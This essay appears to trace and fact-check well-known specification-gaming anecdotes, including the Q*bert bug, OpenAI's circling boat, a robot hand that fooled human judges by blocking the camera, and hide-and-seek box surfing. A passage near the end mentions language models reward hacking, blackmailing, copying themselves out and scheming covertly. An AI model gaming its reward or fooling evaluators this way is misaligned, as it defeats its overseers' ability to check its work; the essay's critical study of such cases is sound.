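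The researchers' software ran the old console game in an emulator. According to the AtariAge user stephena, this was an old version of Stella, a widely used Atari 2600 emulator. It was therefore reasonable to suspect an error in Stella, but not a rewritten game. Some press reports added to the confusion by suggesting that the researchers had used a different version of the game. The Verge's story, as quoted on Slashdot, described the games as "desktop ports" of old Atari titles. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* said the researchers used a PC port, and the BBC reported that they used an "updated version" of the game.

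The player gsampson35 settled most of the question. On 28 March 2018, he announced on AtariAge that the trick had been found, and a few days later he said a YouTube video showed him doing it on his own console. He followed the network's pattern of moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. He reported that the character could reach only the bottom two rows.

This began as one player's report, but it is well supported. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write in the conference paper that the bug "has since been reproduced on the original Atari console" and link to a recording, probably the player's. The Atari Compendium also describes tests on a real cartridge and in Stella, and names Scott Stilphen and Glen Sampson (presumably gsampson35) alongside the three researchers.

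According to the Compendium, if the player repeats the network's moves without the slight pause, a red Coily appears, the blinking round ends and the next one begins normally. With the pause, the round continues. The character can then climb above the bottom rows if it jumps while its cube is blue, which adds to what gsampson35 had found. It can also return to the normal game by jumping on the remaining disc at the lower left. If it reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear, and the round resets.

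### Had no human found it?

Many journalists presented the discovery as a first. Vincent's (2018) headline in The Verge described the AI's method as entirely new. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* called the bug "never-before-seen". Business Insider introduced it as an example of machines finding strategies "that a human never would".

The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* made the broadest claim, that no human was believed to have uncovered "the tricks it used to win". Human players did know about one of those tricks, the one with Coily. The BBC also repeated the mistaken explanation that each fall earned enough points for another life. It contrasted the evolutionary approach with deep reinforcement learning, which it described as imitating biological neural networks. But the Freiburg players were neural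 networks too, with almost the same structure as DeepMind's best-known Atari player.

The claim is harder to judge for the blinking pyramid. On 1 March 2018, the day after LS650 started that thread, Mr SQL wrote that he had seen "this mode on the real hardware once" but hadn't known how he triggered it. The next day, FujiSkunk wrote that it had happened to him often enough that he thought it was a bug in the game, though he could never trigger it reliably.

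FujiSkunk's account is much more specific. He used to tug at the joystick while the game added up the end-of-level bonus, so he could move as soon as the next level began. Sometimes the character jumped off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next level started in an unexpected colour. Coily was always on the board when this happened. He never noticed any extra points, because he always died before he could use the bug.

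Both men wrote after seeing or reading about the clip, and neither pointed to a recording, a magazine or an older bug list. Someone who has just watched a blinking pyramid can easily match it to a vague memory of some other glitch. FujiSkunk was certain it was the same bug, but he was comparing the clip with something he remembered from years of play.

Some of what he described agrees with later findings. He connected the bug with moving the joystick during the bonus, more than three weeks before gsampson35 reported that the trick depended on when the player moved after completing the level. But the clip already showed the character moving at that point, so FujiSkunk could have taken this detail from it. The unexpected colours he described would be stronger evidence, but neither gsampson35 nor the Compendium reports them.

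A few people had quite likely triggered the bug before 2018, since it exists on the original cartridge and Q*bert was popular. There is no good evidence that any of them knew how to trigger it or used it to get high scores. In the conference version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues called the bug "previously unknown", which is fair if it means undocumented. The description "never-before-seen" is probably false.

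Human players had found an exploit that the Freiburg team didn't report. If Q*bert jumps towards Coily or a red ball just as the enemy jumps towards him, the two pass through each other. According to Tempest_2084 and the Compendium, a player who masters the timing becomes quite hard to kill. Tempest_2084 was surprised that the AI hadn't used this exploit.

### The overwritten timer

In July 2020, a user called ChildOfCv, who had been looking at how the game uses its memory, returned to LS650's thread with a possible cause. When a round ends, the game counts a bonus timer down to zero before it shows the next pyramid. ChildOfCv suggested that Coily's position kept overwriting this timer, so it never reached zero.

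According to his explanation, the game stores a list of horizontal positions in memory just before the timer and uses them to draw the objects that fall down the pyramid. The list has one entry for each row except the top, because falling objects first land on the second row. A six-row pyramid therefore needs five entries. If the game tried to store a position for a seventh row, it would overwrite the timer.

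Coily, the snake, could get into this nonexistent row through another bug. Coily has its own movement countdown. At 7 the game picks the next cube, and at 0 it moves Coily there. When a round ends, the game freezes Coily by setting the countdown to 32. If the game has already picked a cube but hasn't yet moved Coily there, the countdown later passes 7 again and the game picks a second cube, so Coily moves two cubes at once. In the network's pattern, the level ended with the character on the bottom row and Coily one row above. A double move downwards would have taken Coily into row 7.

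If this is right, the huge score comes from an end-of-round bonus that never stops. An ordinary round is worth 3,100 points, so 960,000 points is equal to completing about 310 pyramids.

The theory fits FujiSkunk's memory that Coily was always on the board. It may also explain the Compendium's report that the blinking round ends when a red Coily appears. With Coily back on the pyramid, the game would store its position in the proper entry, and the timer could run out. The theory doesn't explain why the character can still move during the bonus, which R.Cade found it normally can't do.

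ChildOfCv called his explanation "just a theory" and said he had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that would let him inspect the memory. He asked for a saved state from a game showing the bug, but nobody in the thread supplied one. The explanation is plausible but untested. Someone with a suitable emulator could easily test it by triggering the bug and checking whether the timer's value in memory changes with Coily's position.

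### The designer who was asked about the wrong version

Much of the 2018 coverage quoted Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game. According to The Verge, the AI researcher Miles Brundage had shared the finding on Twitter, and the Wired reporter Tom Simonite brought Davis into the conversation. Davis said he hadn't worked on the Atari version. He said, "This certainly doesn't look right", but didn't think the arcade game would do the same.

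David Hampton programmed the 1983 Atari version, according to the games database Atarimania. It has different code from the arcade game and leaves out several enemies. Davis could therefore judge whether the recording looked like normal play, but he had no special knowledge of the bug. The BBC mentioned that Davis was unfamiliar with the Atari code, but it didn't name Hampton.

Later versions gave Davis's remark more weight than it deserved. Silicon UK reported in *'Evolutionary' AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* that one of the original developers had "confirmed" that the AI seemed to have found something unintended. GameRevolution misspelled his name as Warren David and presented his unfamiliarity with the Atari code as concern about it.

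Lehman and colleagues repeated a version of the same mistake in their collection. Citing The Verge, they call it surprising that "even the original developers" were unaware of the bug after decades of play. They note in brackets that these developers had made a different version, which removes the reason for surprise. They also refer to several developers, but their source has only one.

Hampton, who later designed the Furby toy, spoke about his career in a 2019 interview with the Computer History Museum. In *Oral history of Qbert programmer David Hampton*, Psionic (2023) tells AtariAge readers that Hampton discusses working on the cartridge about an hour in, but doesn't mention whether the bug came up.

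## The circling boat, the false grasp and the hide-and-seek players

Between 2016 and 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI published three clips that people now cite alongside the older stories. A boat in a racing game circles a lagoon and never finishes the race. A robot hand stops between the camera and an object, so it appears to be holding the object. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker climbs onto a box and rides it across the arena. All three behaviours came from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI explained each one in a post on its website.

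The clips are therefore much easier to trace than the Texas five-in-a-row player. But most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, and later writers have changed some of the details. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells all three stories. It is a sequel to Lehman's collection, and Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its co-authors. The team set out to verify the anecdotes, but its versions of the boat race and hide-and-seek contain mistakes.

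### Why circling beat finishing

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In CoastRunners, most people try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, so they used the score as the reward and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

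The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored well.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the course has 30 targets of equal value, and a perfect racer hits each one once. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every six seconds, or one every two seconds. It matches the perfect racer's total score after 60 seconds and keeps scoring for as long as the game continues. Changing how much each target is worth makes no difference, because both totals change in proportion.

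A bonus for finishing might not have helped. If it were worth 15 targets, the circling boat would need 90 seconds to catch up instead of 60. Reinforcement learning programs also usually give distant rewards less weight than near ones. If a program makes five decisions a second and discounts by 1 per cent at each, a bonus 60 seconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its full value. Letting each target score only once would have been a more reliable fix. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the layout mattered as much as the scoring rule, and the program probably wouldn't have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon.

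OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes the platform on which the program ran. Programs on it received the same screen image as a human player and pressed keys on a virtual keyboard. For browser games with a visible score, a separate neural network read the score off the screen and passed it on as the reward. The score did not indicate that the program was in a race.

Some later accounts get the set-up wrong. Dharna's group call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI's post links to it on Kongregate, a site for browser games. Google DeepMind's 2020 post describes the points as a shaping reward, which suggests that the researchers added them to help the program learn, but they were the game's own score.

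### Twenty per cent better than which humans?

Clark and Amodei reported that the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. They didn't say who the players were, how many there were, how much they had practised, or whether anyone had asked them to maximise the score. If the players were trying to win the race, they would have driven past points that the program turned back to collect, and the comparison would mainly show that the players and the program had different goals.

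The human scores may have come from the Universe project. People could play its games through the same connection as the programs, and OpenAI recorded some of this play to provide baselines and examples to imitate. Playing conditions could greatly affect such a baseline. In Universe's version of Pong, which ran at four times normal speed, people scored only −11 on a scale from −21 to 21.

In another Universe comparison, quoted in XinReality's *OpenAI Universe*, the human player was one OpenAI researcher with five hours of practice. The human players compared with the boat may also have been a few OpenAI employees. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI never released the recordings of human play it had promised and seems to have abandoned the platform.

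Clark and Amodei also made the stronger claim that circling earned more than anyone could get by completing the course normally. An average over human players can't establish this. If three people scored 800, 1,000 and 1,200, a program that scored 1,200 would beat their average by 20 per cent but only equal the best of them. The claim may well be true, but supporting it would require the total points available on one trip around the course, which the post doesn't give.

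The clip is good evidence that the game allowed a boat to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It doesn't show how OpenAI trained the program, how many training runs ended this way, or what the average scores were. Readers have only OpenAI's account to rely on for those details, and its post doesn't name the learning algorithm.

### Small copies of the boat race

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a rerun of the real game. Researchers have instead used a much simpler boat race from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test problems from 2017. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes its rules. The agent, the program that chooses the moves, travels around a wall on a five-by-five grid. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering one of four arrow squares clockwise.

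An agent can step on and off the same arrow repeatedly, gaining 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps. If the track is a ring of eight squares, a full lap gains 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Both strategies earn half a point per step, so the exploit only ties with completing laps, whereas in CoastRunners circling scored higher than racing.

However, it is a much shorter routine to learn, and the researchers found that an agent trained only on these points discovers it. To get ten well-behaved agents for another experiment, they trained them on a hidden score that measured real progress, and all ten went around the track.

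*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results for language models on the same problem. GPT-5-mini averaged about 9 out of a possible 50 or so points of visible reward, and about 13 out of around 45 on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored below zero on both. A successful exploit would produce a high visible reward and a low hidden one, so these averages look more like poor play than successful exploits.

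The grid experiments make OpenAI's explanation more believable because a similar reward led another program to a similar trick, but they can't confirm the details of the original run.

### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies for the boat's behaviour, including having people evaluate what the program did. They thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Less than six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human judgements, and OpenAI's announcement included an example of how the method could fail.

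Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. Nobody writes a reward formula. Instead, four things happen side by side:

1. The agent acts, and the system saves short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor adjusts its estimates so that clips people preferred get higher totals.
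4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on this predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare.

The predictor gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If clip A has the total R(A) and clip B has R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

For totals of 2 and 1, this comes to about 73 per cent. Christiano's group also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the figure to about 71 per cent. If people keep choosing B anyway, training raises B's total relative to A's so that the predictions fit the answers better. The system used several predictors and asked about the pairs on which they disagreed most.

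The method taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. But the predictor learns only which clips people prefer, so it rewards the agent for behavior that merely looks right when people prefer it.

### The hand between the camera and the object

The story of the false grasp comes from a short passage in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray. They wanted a robot to grasp items, but it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping ...".

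Christiano and colleagues' paper explains the method that produced the false grasp, but it contains no grasping task. Its simulated robots run, swim, balance poles and reach for a dot. Only the post records the false grasp itself. Dharna and colleagues cite both the paper and the post.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes the mistake to the single camera angle. A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, so everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot. Suppose an object is 2 metres in front of the camera and 20 centimetres to the right. Its horizontal position in the picture depends on the ratio 0.2/2 = 0.1. A hand 1 metre in front and 10 centimetres to the right has the same ratio, so it covers the object in the picture although the two are about a metre apart. The hand looks larger than it would beside the object, but a judge who doesn't know how large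 it should look may not notice.

Dharna's group describe a person deciding whether the robot was holding the object. In the published method, the person chose between two clips, which makes the trick easier to learn because the hand only had to look closer to a grasp than the hand in the other clip. Early in training, when most clips presumably showed aimless movement, the person could often have chosen a clip in which the hand happened to drift in front of the object. The predictor would then have given such positions a high reward, and the agent would have moved there more often.

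For the paper's other robot tasks, judges had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they had witnessed. If the judges who compared clips of the hand had similar instructions, they could have followed them and still preferred the false grasp.

### "Tricks" and "pretends"

The word "trick" comes from OpenAI. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that the method can lead to behaviours that "trick the evaluators", which fairly describes the effect, since people preferred the clips because they misread them. "Pretends" adds an intention that nobody has reported, both here and for Charles Ofria's digital organisms that "played dead".

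Unlike those organisms, the robot hand came from a system that included a model of people, a reward predictor that estimated which clip they would choose. But nothing in the method represented the false belief behind those choices or rewarded the agent for causing one.

The published animation doesn't show exactly what the original judges saw, because it includes the thick white lines that OpenAI later added to the scene to help them estimate depth. It shows a hand near an object, which makes the explanation easy to understand, but the only evidence that the judges were fooled and that the lines fixed the problem is the researchers' own account. They didn't report how many people judged the clips, how many comparisons went wrong, or how well the robot grasped afterwards.

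The paper documents a different failure of learned rewards more fully. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They linked to videos and recommended collecting judgements throughout training, so that people could respond to new behaviour. The method also failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert with real human judges, possibly because one- or two-second clips of that game are confusing.

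### Hide-and-seek over hundreds of millions of games

The hide-and-seek players' reward didn't depend on anyone's judgement and was close to the real aim of the game. Bowen Baker and six colleagues described the players in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) and in OpenAI's accompanying post, *Emergent tool use*. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither side received a reward for touching boxes or ramps.

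Each team had one to three agents, and a game lasted 240 moves. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, and neither team received any reward during that time. If the reward applied at each of the remaining 144 moves, hiders who stayed hidden for 100 moves and were in view for 44 would finish with 56 points, and the seekers with −56.

The two teams learned by playing against each other, so each new strategy pushed the other team to change its own. The sequence below combines figures from Packt Hub's summary and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

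| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them |
| 380–390 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

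At 240 moves a game, 458 million games come to about 110 billion moves. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team*, the standard set-up took 34 hours and 132.3 million games, or more than 1,000 games a second, to reach the stage where hiders locked the ramps. The 132.3 million figure is higher than the 110 million in the table, perhaps because it comes from a different run.

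Scale also affected whether the strategies appeared. OpenAI varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience the system uses for each update. With the two smallest sizes, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps in the number of games allowed. So if an outsider had trained the agents on modest hardware and seen no box surfing, that would have been only weak evidence against OpenAI's account.

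### Tools, boxes and broken physics

Most of the sequence is ordinary tool use. The researchers gave the agents movable boxes and ramps and the ability to grab and lock them. Locking the ramps was a sensible defence because only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The first four strategies didn't surprise the researchers, who suspected after the fourth that the agents had nothing more to learn.

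Riding on a box did surprise Baker's team. An agent moved by applying a force directly to itself, and Dharna and colleagues quote Baker's team as saying it could do this whether or not it was on the ground. It could also keep hold of a box while standing on it. If an agent of mass m holds a box of mass M this way and applies a force F greater than the floor friction f, the two accelerate together at (F − f)/(m + M).

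A person on top of a real box can't travel this way. To move forward, they have to push the box backwards, and the two forces cancel out for the person and the box together. The simulated agent could push itself forward without pushing back on anything.

In box surfing, the agents used a gap in the design of the game's world to do what the game rewarded. The simulator worked out the motion from the forces it received, and the unrealistic part was the researchers' decision about how agents should move. Dharna's group describe box surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, which is misleading and contradicts the explanation they quote.

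Other behaviours did exploit the way the simulator handled collisions. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall and out of the arena. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upwards. Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented real-world impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but ramps could evidently pass through them.

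Another trick didn't rely on a fault in the physics. When nothing penalised leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. In Dharna's version, the hiders carry a wall and would always win. The trick could have been very effective when it appeared, since a hider that keeps running behind cover does satisfy the reward, but OpenAI's caption, reproduced by Packt Hub, says it happened "in rare cases". The researchers penalised agents for going too far outside the area.

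Box surfing is a doubtful case of specification gaming, because the seekers still found the hiders and the researchers liked the result. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team hadn't expected it but that it was "exciting" when it happened. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted strategies a human might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics. Both accounts could be true, since the researchers ran the experiment to see what competition would produce. A ramp that leaves the arena through a solid wall is a clearer example, because it removes part of the game the researchers had built.

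### What the hide-and-seek footage adds

The video makes the strategies easy to follow, and OpenAI put considerable work into its appearance. The programmers gave the agents oversized heads, wide smiles and bright eyes, partly to make them easy to observe and partly to suit the game. The smile is part of the drawing, though it makes a seeker on a box look pleased with itself.

The footage is good evidence that the strategies occurred in the simulator. The number of games before each one, and how often the rarer tricks appeared, come from the researchers. Quanta's interviews add detail about what surprised them, but Baker and Igor Mordatch, the two people it quotes on this, both worked on the project. Packt Hub notes that the code is on GitHub, so someone could check the physics without repeating the training by placing an agent on a box, applying the force and seeing whether both move.

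The popular accounts vary in how much wrongdoing they imply. Quanta Magazine treats box surfing as inventive tool use and doesn't call it cheating. The World Economic Forum (2019) accurately describes agents that "exploit an unintended feature of the game world". *Ready or Not*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes them as "hacking the game world's physics", and the title of Two Minute Papers' *OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!* implies about as much wrongdoing. Net Literacy's retelling of the boat race, *From OpenAI Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2020), goes further and says the program beat humans by 20 per cent "when it cheated". The boat had broken no rule of the game, and it beat people on points, not in the race.

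Journalists could take the language of broken physics from OpenAI itself. In its Twitter announcement on 17 September 2019, the company said the agents had ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". The Sociable quoted the announcement and wrote that the agents were breaking the simulated laws of physics.

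## How videos, talks and news stories retell the clips

Two Minute Papers, the YouTube channel that presented hide-and-seek as a broken game, had already made a video about older experiments, *4 Experiments Where the AI Outsmarted Its Creators!* It was probably online by 4 May 2018, when Boing Boing published *AI finds solutions its creators didn't anticipate*. A reader commenting on that post welcomed "our elbow-walking, claw-smashing, deceptive, algorithm-short-circuiting overlords", which lists the video's four stories in order.

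In the first story, a robot had to walk while touching the ground with its feet as little as possible. It flipped over and walked on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground. In the second, researchers disabled the fingers of a robot arm, and the arm hit a box at an angle that forced the fingers open. In the third, small robots with lights learned to signal where food and poison were, and then to mislead each other once the reward favoured their own survival. The last is Weimer's story of the sorting program that always returned an empty list.

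The video's lesson is that an AI will "use loopholes instead of common sense". That fits the sorting program, which no longer sorted anything, much better than the first two stories, in which the elbow-walker did walk and the arm did pick up the cube. A viewer who hears all four stories as loopholes misses the distinction Lehman's group drew between badly specified goals and solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected.

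Notes compiled from the video's captions name no researcher or paper for any of the four, although *Specification Gaming Examples* gives a source for at least two. The notes are dated 22 May 2026, so a reader could easily mistake the 2018 video for a new one. One Boing Boing reader enjoyed the anecdotes but complained of "sloppy thinking about evolution", and pointed out that the AI doesn't want anything.

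### Janelle Shane's falling tower

Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, has written about the odd output of neural networks since 2016, according to Scientific American. Her blog, AI Weirdness, started with output such as computer-generated recipes that called for shredded bourbon, and later moved on to image generators and ChatGPT. She told Gizmodo that she became interested in AI just after high school, at a talk by a man who studied evolutionary algorithms.

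Shane (2019) retells several of the old stories in *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, a TED talk of about ten minutes. TED put the talk on YouTube on 13 November 2019, and it has at least 2.8 million views.

She asks the audience to imagine giving an AI some robot parts and telling it to get from Point A to Point B. According to Amara's transcript, she then says AI "tends to" solve this by assembling itself into a tower, falling over and landing at Point B. This seems to combine Sims's falling towers, which had no destination, with David Ha's two-legged walker, which fell across a finish line. "Tends to" is also stronger than the evidence, since nobody has counted how often such experiments produce a tower.

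Her next example is much better. She names Ha, explains that he had to set strict limits on leg size, and plays the clip of what happens without them. Later she describes AIs that gain energy from a simulation's mathematical errors and others that move faster by glitching into the floor. These match Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots, but she names neither researcher and presents both tricks as things AI does whenever it can.

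Shane also helped the stories reach Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits her alongside Lehman's group for at least four entries: Sims's falling creatures, his creatures that knocked their own parts together, Krčah's flipping poles and Cheney's vibrating robots.

Half the talk is about other failures. A network trained to recognise a fish called a tench looked for human fingers, because many of the training photos showed people holding their catch. Amazon abandoned a program for sorting job applications after it learned from past hiring to mark women down. Shane draws the same lesson from all of these failures, that AI is dangerous because "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do".

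She adds that the AI of 2019 had about the computing power of an earthworm. Physics World's review of her book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* repeats the comparison and attributes most of AI's problems to algorithms not being very bright. This explains why a program doesn't guess what its designer meant. It also suggests that a cleverer program would stop exploiting the wording, but Krakovna and her co-authors argue the opposite.

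*The danger of AI is weirder than you think by Janelle Shane* (2025), a post on an education blog, credits her talk with examples of AI colouring historical photos in strange hues and completing nonsensical recipes. Neither is in the transcript. The post gets her general point right, but a teacher who used it to prepare a lesson would wrongly attribute those examples to her.

### An animated wish and two real robots

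On 1 December 2023, the YouTube channel Rational Animations released *Specification gaming: how AI can turn your wishes against you*. It opens with an imaginary device called the outcome pump, which changes the probability of events. In the video's example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. You wish for her to be as far from the building as possible, and it explodes and throws her body clear.

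The video then turns to the Lego arm and the false grasp. The narrator describes the Lego reward more precisely than most versions do, adding that it counted only when the arm was not touching the block, so the arm couldn't score just by holding the block in the air. For the false grasp, the narrator first lets viewers think that the robot has succeeded, then tells them to look closely at where the hand is. Viewers can therefore briefly make the same mistake as OpenAI's judges.

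The narrator cites DeepMind's 2020 article for these failures but doesn't name the team behind either robot. The narrator also says that one robot "learned to fool the humans", which has the same problem as OpenAI's "trick". The video admits that a robot flipping a block in a simulation harms nobody, but its lesson is that any stated goal is a "leaky" stand-in for the real one, and that the leaks matter more as systems become more capable.

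Robert Miles, who narrates the Rational Animations video, had already made his own video, *9 Examples of Specification Gaming*. In the narration, he refers viewers to it for more cases and says he picked those nine because they were particularly interesting. That description is fair because it doesn't suggest that the nine are typical.

Miles wrongly says in the video that an organisation accepts applications for its AI safety courses on a rolling basis. The makers handled their mistake well by correcting it in the video and marking it in the published script.

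Google DeepMind's post also opens with fiction, the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Readers are unlikely to mistake Midas or the outcome pump for an experiment. Both stories illustrate the problem with careless wishes, and the real cases that follow can then serve as evidence that it happens.

### News stories, lists and briefings

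Kotaku reported on Krakovna's list after game developers and journalists shared it on Twitter, among them Jim Crawford, who created the puzzle series *Frog Fractions*. Kotaku named Krakovna, quoted her warning that the category is somewhat vague, and correctly credited the boat race example to OpenAI. But it wrongly said that Tom Murphy had used high scores to teach programs to play NES games, when he never told his program which number was the score.

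Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* is joky but careful. It gives the title of the collection by Lehman's group, the names of its first authors, and the version and date of the preprint, and it credits the reader who sent it in. The item retells one anecdote, about the game NERO, in which players train robots and put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. The item also reports that the NERO team closed the loophole and that the robots then walked around the walls, which many retellings leave out.

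By contrast, *Can AI Outsmart Humans?*, on the site of the software company DLabs, attributes what appears to be the same collection to "Researchers at Cornell University". Cornell probably got the credit because it ran the preprint server where the collection first appeared. Readers of the post therefore don't learn that people from many research groups signed their own stories, which is the most useful fact about the collection. The post also describes the programs as designed for everyday problems, although most were research experiments.

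Policy writers also use the clips. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing from a research centre at Georgetown University, footnotes a source for each story but calls the five-in-a-row player from Austin a tic-tac-toe bot. Most readers will picture a three-by-three board, where no move could be far enough away to crash an opponent.

Errors add up faster when a writer strings several stories together from memory or from short summaries. *Specification Gaming*, a short essay from Exile Lifestyle, describes a program that was told to get the high score in a video game and used a flaw in the code to put its name at the top of the high-score list. The essay calls this "a real example". The nearest entry in Krakovna's spreadsheet has no high-score list. It is about Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items. The essay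 also describes software agents that grew long legs so that they could fall across the finish line "before their competitors", but Ha's walker had no competitors. Both changes make the stories easier to picture and turn them into contests that the machine wins by cheating.

### What works from 2025 and 2026 use

The old clips are still in use. A spring 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois illustrates specification gaming with a pinball program that moves the ball onto a scoring switch, then nudges the table forever to keep the ball rolling back and forth over it. The slides give the title, authors and journal of the 2019 paper behind the story. According to Krakovna's spreadsheet, the program did this without causing a tilt, the penalty for shaking the table too hard.

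An undated explainer on specification gaming, saved in June 2026, still uses the boat race as an example. It says the boat scored about 20 per cent more than human players and "never finished a single race". OpenAI did not report how many races the program ran, so the second claim goes beyond the source.

People who use AI at work now tend to hear about language models instead. IT Revolution, which organises conferences for technology managers, has a talk by a member of the team that tested GPT-4 before its release. The talk must date from late 2025 or later, because the speaker mentions an AI system placing first in the ICPC, a university programming contest. The speaker's examples include reward hacking, blackmail and models that copy themselves out of their systems. The speaker also cites a finding that models punished for scheming openly go on to scheme more covertly.

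Educative, which sells programming courses, also bases its lesson on language-model agents that can use a computer's command line. One of its two main examples is a coding agent that wins by hacking the rules of its task. Educative tells engineers that this "isn't a future-tense problem", a claim that would be hard to support with the example of a boat in a 2016 browser game.

These works are too few to establish a trend, but the difference in audience makes sense. Someone who has never written a program can understand a clip of a burning boat in five seconds. To see a coding agent's cheating, a viewer usually has to read a file, and the cheating matters most to people who are about to give such an agent access to their own files.

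The newer cases also raise the question of whether words such as "knows" and "decides" apply, which hardly came up with the older ones. Sims's falling towers contained nothing that represented what he wanted. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and may be able to describe the intended task correctly while it cheats. Writers need evidence for those words in either case, but they can't rule them out for language models on the same grounds as for the towers.

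### The Roomba that drove backwards

The story of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, comes from one tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh, who had connected a neural network to the Roomba and set up a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back". The tweet's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 8 November 2018.

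The explanation makes sense. Suppose the reward is the Roomba's speed in metres per second, minus 1 for each bump its sensors detect. If it drives forwards at 0.3 metres per second and hits something every ten seconds, it earns an average of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per second. If it drives backwards at the same speed, the sensors detect no bumps and it earns the full 0.3.

This works only if speed counts equally in both directions. If the reward treated backward movement as negative speed, reversing would earn −0.3 per second, less than standing still. If the program measured actual movement, a Roomba that backed into a wall would also lose its speed reward, even though no sensor registered the bump, but if it used the speed it had told the wheels to turn, the Roomba could push against the wall and still score. The tweet doesn't include either detail.

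Without the speed reward, the failure would have been different. A November 2019 Science Friday segment about Shane's book describes a robot that has to avoid walls and stays where it is. Standing still is the best policy when the robot is penalized for bumps and not rewarded for moving. Smingleigh's speed reward rules that out, and it is the kind of fix a designer would try first.

Krakovna's spreadsheet quotes the tweet in full, names its author and links to it. It also credits a Tumblr blog, Butterfly in the Well, for passing the story on. The space for a video or image is empty, so readers can see that the only evidence is one pseudonymous person's tweet, with no recording, code or known replication.

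The next retelling, the Exile Lifestyle essay, leaves that information out. It mentions the vacuum cleaner in the same sentence as Ha's walker, which has a published paper and video behind it, and gives no source for either. The two stories therefore look equally well supported, although the vacuum cleaner story still rests on the tweet.

Smingleigh's account may well be exactly right. Hobbyists aren't expected to publish papers about their vacuum cleaners, and the reward would favour the behaviour he described under fairly ordinary assumptions. But the same list has a better example for writers who want a robot that learned to go backwards. In a 2004 paper on teaching with Lego robots, Peter Vamplew described a robot that could only turn left, turn right or move forward, and was rewarded for staying on a track. Instead of following a curve, it learned to back up along a straight section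 by alternating left and right turns.

### The network that detected the weather

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the researchers' photos perfectly but fails on new ones. Somebody then notices that all the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

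Many more people have told the tank story than the Roomba story, but none of them has identified the original experiment. Gwern Branwen, whose list of AI failures contributed to Krakovna's, spent years looking for a source. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collects dozens of versions and concludes that the experiment probably never happened.

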